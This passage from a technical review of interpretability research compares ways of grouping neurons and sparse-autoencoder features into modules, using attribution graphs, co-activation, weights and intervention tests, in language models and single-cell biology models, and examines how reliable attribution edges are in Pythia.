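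This average has two weaknesses. A pair that appears together on only one prompt, and matches there, gets the same similarity as a pair that matches on fifty. Chance also raises the scores, because a $W$ profile over five candidate answers has only five entries, and two random directions in five dimensions have a cosine above 0.5 about 16% of the time. Since ADAG removes negative cosines before averaging, chance matches on some prompts aren't offset by mismatches on others. For random directions, $w$ would average 0.19 instead of 0.

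ADAG then applies spectral clustering to the table of similarities. The analyst chooses the number of groups, which was 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition.

### Similar roles and dense connections

ADAG does not use the edges of the attribution graph to group its neurons. A group can include neurons with no connection to one another, such as neurons in the same layer, which can't be connected.

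For example, suppose twelve neurons form two separate pathways, one starting from the city and the other from the word "capital". Each pathway has three steps with two neurons per step, and every neuron connects to both neurons in the next step of its pathway with an edge of weight 1. Maximising modularity returns the two pathways, with a $Q$ of 0.5. A person drawing supernodes would pair the two neurons at each step within each pathway. Those six pairs have no internal edges, so this grouping has a $Q$ of −0.19. A directed stochastic block model could in principle find the pairs, because it allows groups whose members connect only to nodes outside the group.

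ADAG can find the pairs only if the profiles of different steps differ. The profiles record where a neuron's influence begins and ends but not the route in between. Suppose a Dallas neuron activates a Texas neuron, is its only input, and affects the answer only through it. The two neurons then have proportional profiles and a similarity of 1, although one represents the city in the question and the other an intermediate step. Real circuits branch, which makes the profiles less alike, but ADAG still produced a group labeled "Dallas Texas". The researchers' hand-made supernodes for the same question kept Dallas and Texas separate.

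### Comparing clustering methods

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG with several alternatives on the capitals questions, using three measures. The first is how much the groups vary in size, expressed as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The second is the silhouette score. If $a$ is a neuron's average distance to the other members of its group, and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group, its score is

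$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and 0 means a neuron is as close to another group as to its own. The third measure is the share of pairs of neurons in the same group that have opposite effects on every candidate answer. The table gives the results for 64 groups.

| Method | Variation in size | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG: harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
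| Ordinary mean, normalised Laplacian | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, plain Laplacian | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, plain Laplacian | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the combined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering on the combined profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

The last row is close to the worst case, in which one of the 64 groups contains almost every neuron and the variation in size is about $\sqrt{63}$, or 7.9. ADAG avoids this imbalance and almost never puts opposing neurons together, which makes its groups more useful for interventions.

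However, its silhouette scores are low, at 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16. A score of 0.19 is roughly what we would get if each neuron were 19% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.25 indicate no substantial cluster structure. The neurons' roles seem to vary gradually, and the boundaries between groups depend partly on how many groups the analyst asks for.

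The other two measures favour ADAG by design. The harmonic mean gives opposing neurons a similarity of zero, and the normalised Laplacian tends to produce groups of similar size. Such groups are easier to read, but a model may well use five neurons for one step and two hundred for another. The comparison also lacks a null model, such as ADAG's silhouette score on shuffled profiles.

### The capitals test

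Interventions provide better evidence. For the question about Dallas, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Arora and colleagues then zeroed the activations of one group at a time.

| Group set to zero | Austin | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| Capital city first token | 0.2% at most | Texas, 93.4% |
| Capital city initiation | 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
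| Suppression of southern capitals | 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

For each of the other 21 groups in this circuit, the probability of Austin stayed between 94.1% and 96.9%.

Without the "capital city first token" group, the model names the right state but not its capital. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, some of the probability moves to "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta", which begin the names of other states' capitals. We would expect these effects if the "Dallas Texas" group helps to identify the state and the "capital city first token" group turns a state into its capital. But Austin remains the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so other neurons must also carry information about the state.

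The same test gave weaker results for other states. On a question whose answer was Sacramento, removing the "Los Angeles California" group left the correct answer at 89.1%, compared with 93% to 95% when most other groups were removed. On a question about a city in Georgia, the model seems to have ranked "Georgia" above "Atlanta" before any group was removed, at about 63% to 34%. Removing the "Georgia Savannah" group lowered "Atlanta" to 5.5% but raised "Georgia" to 75.8%, which is odd if the group represents the state.

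Arora and colleagues also ran ADAG on Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba. Removing one group cut the probability of Austin to 2.6%, and removing another cut it to 1.0%. Removing any of the other 14 left it at 99.2% or more. In the 1.0% case, the most likely continuation became a formatting mark, so part of the drop may come from general disruption of the model. Removing random sets of neurons with the same total attribution would be a useful control. The other 14 groups don't provide one, because many of them concern other states and contribute little to this answer.

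Language models wrote the group labels from the average profiles. Another model tries to predict the profile from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. On eight hand-made supernodes, descriptions by a language model scored 0.77 for what the neurons read, about the same as an expert's 0.78. For what the neurons write, the model's descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The short labels are less dependable. For example, group 14 is labeled "Huntington state names" in the results for single questions and "West North" in the full list of groups.

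### Groups that matter only together

In the addition experiment, Arora and colleagues built graphs for 10,000 two-digit sums and divided the neurons into 256 groups. Many groups respond to a recognisable property of the sum. One is active mainly when the total is near 40 or 140, and another mainly when the total is even. This fits earlier findings that the model adds by combining many rough rules.

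They then examined how the model adds 18 and 24. It still gave 42 a probability of at least 70% when they zeroed or doubled any single group's activations. The groups may still matter, because removing one rough rule leaves the others to determine the answer. Testing this would require removing several groups at once, such as all those that favour totals near 42 and all those that favour even totals, and comparing the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects.

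Arora and colleagues also found groups whose activity affects how often the model gives harmful medical advice.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo, who posted the first version of their method in November 2025, group features by their responses to other prompts. Their features come from transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. A language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts in the original one, such as a sentence that names Austin as the capital of Texas. Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles:

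- it represents one word, if it is most active on the same content word in nearly every probe
- it represents a concept, if it is most active on several related content words
- it represents a relationship, if its activity spreads over much of each probe
- it promotes a word, if it is in layer 7 or later and is most active on small words such as "is" just before that content word.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. In the Dallas graph, this procedure put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A public hand-made version has 21 features in five supernodes.

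In the main test, Birardi and Paulo try to swap one answer for another. To change the answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul, they suppress the supernodes for Indiana and its capital and strengthen those for Minnesota and its capital. A swap succeeds if the model's continuation contains the start of the new answer. The table compares the supernodes with random sets of features of the same size from the same layers, and with the most influential features in the graph.

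| Questions about | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes' success rates are inflated because a pair of answers counts as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes works, at a strength tuned for that pair. With only the best combination (state and capital) and a fixed strength, the rate for capitals was 43.6%. The random control had only three attempts per pair, but the extra attempts don't explain the gap between the supernodes and the control. Seven random attempts, each succeeding 0.7% of the time, could reach at most 5%.

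Adding the city features to the state and capital features lowered the success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that city features encode what the model has read rather than what it should produce. ADAG appears to have put Dallas and Texas in one group, and an analyst using such a group could not leave out the city features while keeping the state features.

They also compared their supernodes with the hand-made ones by using each set to try to change the answers for the 49 other states to Austin. Their supernodes succeeded for 40 states and the hand-made ones for 38, a difference too small to matter. The hand-made supernodes needed only 4 features strengthened on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic ones. When they shuffled the labels of the hand-made supernodes among their features, none of the answers changed to Austin. Strengthening the 100 most influential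 features worked for six states.

The four roles are a convenient division. When Birardi and Paulo clustered about 8,000 features by the measurements behind the rules, the best number of groups was 8, 10 or 13, depending on the method. Moving any one of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so their exact values matter little.

### A language model as annotator

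Patel, Zhang and Hu take a simpler approach in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026). GPT-5 mini first describes each feature, using five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups based on the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and assigns the remaining features in batches. Last, it merges or removes groups that don't help explain the answer. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

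They tested the method on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It produced a group for the correct state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the method missed, and in the third it contained none. Suppressing the intermediate group generally made the correct answer less likely, while strengthening it made the answer more likely. This is evidence that the groups are more than good guesses, which matters because GPT-5 mini saw the question and presumably knew which state it referred to.

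Patel and colleagues used two automated scores on 15 graphs with hand-made supernodes. For the first, a language model reads ten feature descriptions and has to pick the one that belongs to a group. For the second, it reads ten texts and has to pick the five that activate the group's features.

| Groups | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
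| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups match the hand-made ones on the second score and beat them on the first, but the first comparison isn't entirely fair. GPT-5 mini formed its groups from the same descriptions that the test uses. The wrong options are features outside every group. The human annotators grouped only about 34 features per graph, so they probably left out many that would have fitted their groups, which makes the wrong options harder to reject. The rise from 80.8% to 93.4% when GPT-5 mini groups all the features may have the same cause.

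Results on arithmetic show that a grouping can score well without being informative. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along two routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the total. On about 200 addition problems, GPT-5 mini produced 1,885 groups, but only 12 had names referring to an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after a symbol in the question, such as a digit or the plus sign. Yet in a sample of 20 attribution graphs from these problems, the groups scored 87% and 70% on the two tests. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

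When applied to Gemma's neurons, using graphs from ADAG's software, the method placed only 21.6% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, it found no neuron group for Vermont, the intermediate step. Neurons may therefore be good enough for tracing a circuit but harder than transcoder features to name from the texts that activate them. This is a reason to describe neurons by ADAG's profiles instead.

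Annotating a graph takes few resources, so researchers can search many graphs for surprises. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had a language model rate them, and inspected the ten most promising, of which two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The text had not mentioned water, but the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

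### What the graph adds

All three methods use the attribution graph to select features, but none groups them by the edges that connect them. ADAG retains some information about the flow of influence, because its profiles sum over every route from the prompt to a neuron and from the neuron to the answers. Probe prompting groups features only by when they are active, and GPT-5 mini only by their descriptions. Patel and colleagues consider it a limitation to ignore the flow, because human annotators often trace the edges backwards from the answer.

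The edges may not be necessary for simple factual questions, since the two methods that ignore them did about as well as people on the available tests. Arithmetic is a better place to look for a benefit. ADAG's profiles revealed groups for even totals and totals near 42, while descriptions of typical texts mostly led to groups for digits and symbols. The two experiments used different models and types of feature, so this only hints that measuring a feature's effects on the task helps.

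Birardi and Paulo's swap test could settle the question, because it works with any grouping. One could group the features in a single set of graphs by Leiden on the edges, by ADAG's profiles, by probe responses and by text descriptions, then count the successful swaps for each grouping, using the same number of features each time. Birardi and Paulo did not compare their groups with any clustering algorithm because, they said, the field has no standard one.

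*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does run Leiden, but on a different graph. It finds the most important neurons for each prompt and connects those that repeatedly appear together across prompts. These edges resemble co-attribution more than influence, so neurons that carry out different steps of one task can share a group because they are all important for the same prompts. ADAG is meant to separate those steps. The paper uses the constant Potts model, which suits a search for small groups, and then tests on new prompts whether each group is necessary and sufficient for the prediction within certain layers.

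### Modularity figures for language models

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, January 2026) reports modularity values of 0.55 to 0.78 for language-model circuits. The paper defines modularity as the edge weight inside modules divided by the weight between them, so these are not values of $Q$. Taken literally, the ratios mean that only 35% to 44% of the weight is inside modules, so $Q$ could not exceed 0.44 and would be lower after subtracting the share expected by chance. The paper has no null model, so its values don't show that the circuits are more modular than random graphs. It also claims to reduce the search for a circuit from about $2^n$ steps to $n^2 \log n$ for $n$ features. The proof counts the steps of the faster search but does not show that it finds the right circuit.

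*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports standard modularity for a graph of GPT-2's attention heads. Louvain divided the 133 heads in the main connected part into five groups, with a $Q$ of 0.283. The graph has 717 edges, or about 10.8 per head, and the formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives a $Q$ of 0.27 for a random graph of that size. The comparison is rough because the formula ignores the unequal edge weights and degrees, but the modularity score alone is weak evidence for the groups.

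A better reason is that the five induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, were in the same group in all ten Louvain runs. Randomly assigning heads to groups of these sizes would put all five together about 0.2% of the time.

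## Single-cell models: groups from co-activation, without attributions

An analyst can also build a feature graph without attributions, by connecting features that tend to be active at the same time. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) does this for two models of biological cells, Geneformer and scGPT. Each model learned from the gene activity of about 30 million individual cells, and processes a cell's genes much as a language model processes words. Researchers don't yet know whether such models learn which genes control which others, or only which genes tend to be active in the same cells.

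The nodes are SAE features. Each layer has its own SAE, with 4,608 features in Geneformer and 2,048 in scGPT. At each position, which represents one gene in one cell, the SAE keeps the 32 most active features and sets the rest to zero.

### The co-activation graph

The edges use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two features are active together with how often they would be by chance:

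$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of positions at which feature $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share at which both features are active. The average Geneformer feature is active at 0.7% of positions, so two unrelated features with that rate would both be active at about 196 of the 4.06 million positions in the data. If they are both active at 784, their PMI is 2.

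Kendiukhov kept an edge if its PMI passed a permutation test at the 0.1% level. In Geneformer's first layer, 446,324 of the 10.6 million possible edges passed, or about 194 per feature. Only about 10,600 would be expected to pass by chance. But with this much data, even a weak association can pass. If the positions were independent, two average features would need to coincide only about 22% more often than chance to pass.

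The Leiden algorithm then divided each layer separately, at the standard resolution of 1.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Modules in total | 141 | 76 |
| Modules per layer | 6–12 | 5–7 |
| Average features per module | 576 | 311 |
| Share of features in a module | 96.0–99.5% | 96.3% on average |

These modules are large, and some may combine several smaller groups. By Fortunato and Barthélemy's rule, modularity can fail to separate groups with fewer than about 945 internal edges in a graph of this size. A group of 40 features that all connect to one another has only 780 internal edges, so it could be missed.

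The paper reports no modularity score. A score would have been informative, because the formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives a $Q$ of only about 0.05 for a random graph this dense.

Features in the same module have SAE directions that are barely more similar than those of features in different modules. The average cosine between two directions is only 0.075 standard deviations higher within modules than between them. If the cosines are normally distributed, a random pair from the same module is more similar than a random pair from different modules about 52% of the time.

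### Matches with biological databases

To find out what a feature responds to, Kendiukhov listed the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether known gene groups were over-represented in the list. The groups came from five databases of biological processes, pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. After a correction for the number of tests, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's matched at least one group. For example, one feature in Geneformer's first layer is most active on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division.

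The paper names the modules but does not test them in this way. The six modules in Geneformer's first layer are named cell cycle, immune signalling, metabolism, translation, protein quality control and cell structure. The paper set a target of at least 20 modules that match pathways, and it counts all 141 towards it.

Themes are easy to find in groups this large. The average module in the first layer has 763 features, so their gene lists total about 15,000 entries, while a typical cell in the data has only about 2,000 genes. Shuffling the features among the modules would show whether each theme is more concentrated than expected by chance.

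Part of the agreement also follows from how the graph is built. The graph connects features that are active on the same genes in the same cells. These features tend to have similar gene lists, and therefore similar database matches, so the databases are not an independent check on the modules.

A similar problem affects the unmatched features. Between 95% and 98.5% of them share a module with matched features, but Kendiukhov cautions that this may be nearly unavoidable when 6 to 12 modules cover almost every feature. In the first layer, every unmatched feature that belongs to a module shares it with matched features. This overlap may therefore be only weak evidence that the unmatched features represent undiscovered biology.

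Outside labels are not ground truth, and agreement with them means little without a baseline. Genes that work together are often active in the same cells, so clustering the raw gene data would presumably match many of the same database groups. Comparing those matches with the SAE's would show what the model adds.

### The test of regulatory knowledge

A transcription factor is a protein that turns other genes up or down. To test whether Geneformer encodes which genes each factor controls, Kendiukhov used data from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in a line of leukaemia cells. The test covered 100 suppressed genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets, and used 20 cells for each. Kendiukhov recorded which features in layer 11 changed compared with untreated cells. A transcription factor passed if its known targets were over-represented among the top genes of those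 features.

Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factors passed (6.2%), short of the 30% target the paper had set. With a second SAE, trained on immune, kidney and lung cells as well, 5 of the 48 passed at the same layer. None of these five was among the original three, which suggests that chance played a large part. If each test had a 5% false-positive rate, we would expect 2.4 passes by chance.

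Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not in the SAE. But the test may have been too weak to find regulatory knowledge. On average, only 2.54 features changed per suppressed gene, which leaves about 50 genes to search for targets, and the database of known targets is incomplete. Applying the same test to the measured changes in gene activity would show how many transcription factors could pass at all.

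### Knowledge in the data and computation in the model

The database matches and the regulation test concern what the model has learned about cells, not whether the modules show how it computes. A model could compute in well-separated modules without having learned anything about gene regulation, and it could also have groups of features that match every known pathway but never use the features in a group together.

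Co-activation alone cannot settle this. The co-activation graph for layer 11 depends only on the layers up to and including layer 11. Deleting every later layer would break the model but leave the graph and its modules unchanged. Attributions would change, because they depend on the output. This is why co-attribution found the interacting pair in the four-feature model, while correlations between the inputs missed it.

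The atlas does include causal tests of single features. Kendiukhov zeroed 50 well-annotated features in Geneformer, one at a time, and measured how the output changed. The change was typically 2.36 times as large for genes that matched the feature's annotation as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, perhaps because the experiment replaced all the measured activity levels with 1. Neither experiment removed a whole module.

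In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured edges by ablation, zeroing 120 Geneformer features one at a time and recording which features in later layers changed. A pair of features counted as an edge if the later one changed by at least half a standard deviation on average, and in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. This gave 52,116 edges.

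The study compares these with PMI edges between layers. Between 91% and 95% of the features that responded to an ablation were also the target of some PMI edge. Kendiukhov takes this overlap as validation of both methods, but nearly every feature is the target of some PMI edge, as the following table shows.

| Layers | Share of all active features with a PMI edge | Share of ablation targets with a PMI edge |
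|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The overlap is almost exactly what we would get by picking targets at random. The two sets of edges also share no source features, so no edge appears in both. The comparison therefore doesn't show that co-activation tracks influence.

Edges that do measure the model's computation can still predict biology poorly. When Kendiukhov used the ablation edges to predict how suppressing one gene affects another, the predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs. Even this accuracy may not reflect any knowledge of gene regulation. About 80% of the edges in the main Geneformer graph are negative. If 80% of the predictions and 61% of the measured changes were negative, predictions unrelated to the measured changes would be right about as often.

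Co-activation can still be a good way to find candidate groups for a causal test. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with SAE features of Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They connected features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. They then dropped features that are common in ordinary text and treated each connected piece of the graph as a group. The correlation threshold is easy to meet on a short prompt, since two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of 1.

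The researchers therefore removed each group and selected those that changed the answer most, usually only two or three. They then tested these groups on questions with different wording. For example, suppressing the group for China and strengthening the one for Nigeria made the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. Such swaps succeeded in 96% of cases for facts about countries, 75% for translations and 48% for changes to verbs.

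### Communities from weights

A network's weights also define a graph, which can be built without input data. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) treats neurons as features and marks each connection as positive, negative or too weak to count. It then fits a statistical model that groups neurons in the same layer if they have similar connections to the layers before and after. Like a stochastic block model, this model can group neurons that aren't connected to one another.

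To test the method, the researchers built three independent networks with 15 neurons in each layer and generated 5,000 examples from them. They trained one larger network on all the data, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. The method divided each layer into three communities, which corresponded to the three original networks. The method needs the number of communities in advance, so the test doesn't show that it can discover how many there are.

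Watanabe and colleagues could not tell from the weights alone what each community does, so they replaced each input with its average and measured the change in the community, then replaced the community's activations with their averages and measured the change in each output. In a network that classified simple drawings, several communities in the same layer had similar roles. The researchers suggested measuring these effects for each neuron before clustering the neurons by them, which is close to what ADAG later did.

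*Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community* (Lan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach. The method tries up to 20 communities per layer and picks the number that scores best on similarity within communities and separation between them. In a network that reads handwritten digits, switching off one first-layer community lowered accuracy on the digit 3 by about 33%. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in the weights, although switching off random groups of the same size would be a useful comparison.

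### Dividing neurons and inputs together

The same neurons may work together on some inputs and not on others. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, therefore divide neurons and inputs at the same time. They applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each module consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of inputs $S_k$, and the method maximises

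$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \cdot \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k|\,|S_k|}}$$

where $K$ is the number of modules and $\xi$ is the average activation of neurons on the inputs in their own module, after putting all neurons on a common scale. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron to the module that raises the score most, does the same for each input, and repeats until nothing moves.

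The second factor is larger when the modules are closer to equal in size. Suppose there are 100 neurons, 100 inputs and two modules. An even split of both gives a factor of 2,500, while a 90–10 split of both gives about 198. The uneven split would therefore need nearly 13 times the average activation of the even split to match its score, even if the model uses one large module and one small one.

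To test whether the modules are informative, Yu and colleagues described each input by the average activation of each module, then trained a linear classifier to predict the input's category, such as mathematics, coding or translation, from these $K$ numbers. On new inputs to the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right 60.0% of the time with 5 modules, compared with 52.5% for the best of five standard clustering methods. With 20 modules, the figures were 81.8% and 79.9%.

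The method therefore has a clear advantage with few modules, but most of the accuracy with 20 modules does not depend on it. Random groups of neurons would be a better baseline, since their average activity probably also differs between code and prose. The test shows that the modules carry information about the topic, but not that the model uses them as units. Neurons are most active on the inputs in their own module, but this is not evidence of such use either, because the algorithm maximises it. An ablation could test whether removing the "programming" neurons harms programming more than other tasks.

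### Weights, co-activation and attribution compared

The three kinds of edge support different conclusions.

| Edge | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Two neurons have a direct connection, or similar connections | The connection matters on real inputs |
| Co-activation | Two features occur together in the data | Later layers use them, jointly or at all |
| Co-attribution | Two features matter for the same outputs | They interact |

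The size of a weight can also be arbitrary. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input unchanged. If such a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, the network's outputs stay the same. But the edges change, and the communities may change too.

No published study appears to compare all three kinds of edge on one model, but two come close. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) analysed 249 small networks that classify handwritten digits. It grouped the neurons in each hidden layer by maximising modularity, using several measures of similarity. Some measures compared what drives the neurons, including how their activations vary together, while others compared what the neurons affect, such as their influence on the output.

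Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the measures did not all give similar groups. Measures of the same type usually agreed well, but groups based on what drives a neuron had little in common with groups based on its effects, and the gap was slightly larger in untrained networks. Co-activation was therefore a poor guide to which neurons in these networks have similar effects. An attribution typically combines a neuron's activation with its effect on the output, so a co-attribution graph mixes the two types of similarity. ADAG measures them separately and requires both.

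Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared weights with correlations between activations as graph edges in image classifiers. They applied spectral clustering to both graphs and tested the resulting groups against random groups of the same size from the same layer. Neither kind of edge was clearly better. In one large network, removing a group typically did roughly 50% more damage than removing a random group when the edges were weights, and roughly 30% more when they were correlations. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, removing either kind of group did less damage on average than removing a random one.

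In that second network, optimised images could excite the correlation-based groups about twice as strongly as random groups, while they excited the weight-based groups less strongly than random ones. But this test favours correlation-based groups, because neurons that are often active together are easier to excite with one image.

The three planted networks of Watanabe and colleagues would be good for comparing all three kinds of edge, since the right groups are known. The original inputs were independent, so neurons from different networks had unrelated activations, and a co-activation graph would probably find the groups too. Correlating the inputs of different networks would make the task harder for co-activation without changing the right groups.

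## Pythia sparse autoencoders: how reliable the edges are

Unlike a co-activation edge, an influence edge accounts for later layers, but it is only an estimate. A partition can be no better than the edges it is based on. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested influence edges on Pythia, a family of small open language models. Features in this section are SAE features, except where a study uses neurons or larger components.

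### Selection in a TopK SAE

An SAE's encoder scores every feature. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ features with the highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. The score of each kept feature becomes its coefficient, the weight of its direction in the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of their 32,768 features at each position in the text.

Li's graph connects the features of one layer's SAE to those of the next layer's. The edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

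$$W_{ji} = e_j^{\top} J\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the activations, $J$ is the Jacobian of the model's computation between the two layers, and $e_j$ contains the weights with which the second SAE scores feature $j$. Multiplying the edge by a change in feature $i$'s coefficient predicts the change in feature $j$'s score. An attribution graph applies these predictions only to the features that the second SAE has already selected, and assumes that the selection stays the same.

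Suppose $k = 2$ and three features in the second SAE score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention in the earlier layer then changes each score by only 0.1.

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

C takes B's place, so two coefficients change by 3.0 although no score changes by more than 0.1. The attribution graph predicts the scores of A and B perfectly but misses the swap. Li measures the error by dividing the length of the error vector by the length of the true change, so a perfect prediction gives an error of 0 and predicting no change gives an error of 1. The error here is 0.98. A typical attribution graph includes only active features, so C would not be a node in it.

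Such swaps are common. Li set one feature at a time to zero in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, and the next layer's selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a feature's coefficient by only 10% still changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. When zeroing a feature changed the selection, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients, on average. The coefficient of a feature that entered or left typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

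### Selecting again

Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of unselected features, then selects the top $k$ again. A feature's margin is how far its score would have to move for the feature to enter or leave the selection. In the example, the margin graph would predict all three coefficients exactly. The table gives its median errors on real SAEs after zeroing one feature.

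| SAE pair | Attribution graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

A ReLU SAE keeps every feature with a positive score, so a feature's coefficient is near zero when it turns on or off and doesn't jump. Zeroing a feature turned at least one other feature on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The ReLU and TopK SAEs in the last two rows also differ in training, so how they select features may not explain the whole gap.

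Many newer SAEs use a third rule, JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. A coefficient still jumps when its score crosses the threshold, but activating one feature doesn't deactivate another. Li did not measure how much this matters.

The margin graph's advantage shrinks when an analyst removes several features at once, as when ablating a module. In the first pair in the table, removing all 16 selected features gave the margin graph a median error of 0.670, slightly higher than the attribution graph's 0.631. Rerunning the model is therefore a better way to find out what a module does than adding up edges. For 48 interventions at a single position, rerunning the relevant part of the model was also faster, taking 2.9 milliseconds compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.

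### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the output

Li then tested whether better predictions of the coefficients give better predictions of what the model does. The test used prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". Li changed one feature in layer 3, recorded how the preference changed, and compared that change with the effect of putting each graph's predicted coefficients into layer 4. The table gives the mean error over 4,893 interventions, in the units of the model's output scores.

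| Coefficients put into layer 4 | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Attribution graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Even the exact coefficients did worse than predicting no change, so the problem is in how the test converts coefficients into activations. An SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activations, and Li's test kept that part as it was before the intervention.

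For example, suppose features A, B and C have perpendicular directions and the layer's activation is $5A + 3B + 2.9C$. The SAE reconstructs $5A + 3B$ and leaves out $2.9C$. After the intervention, the activation is almost the same, $4.9A + 2.9B + 3C$, but the SAE now reconstructs $4.9A + 3C$ and leaves out $2.9B$. Adding the old missing part to the new reconstruction gives $4.9A + 5.9C$, which counts C almost twice and omits B. The attribution graph's prediction is $4.9A + 2.9B + 2.9C$, which is nearly right because it leaves out the SAE's switch from B to C.

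In the public TopK SAEs, features entering and leaving the active set typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the total change in the model's activations. Inside the model, an opposite change in the part the SAE doesn't reconstruct cancels the excess. The output test covered only one pair of SAEs and one task, but the cancellation appeared in all five pairs.

An attribution graph can therefore predict poorly which features an intervention switches on, but better predict the intervention's effect on the model. Some of Kendiukhov's ablation edges between Geneformer features may also reflect one feature replacing another at the cutoff, because those SAEs keep a fixed number of features too. Requiring a change in the same direction in most cells would remove the swaps that vary from cell to cell, but not the consistent ones.

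### Training the SAE again

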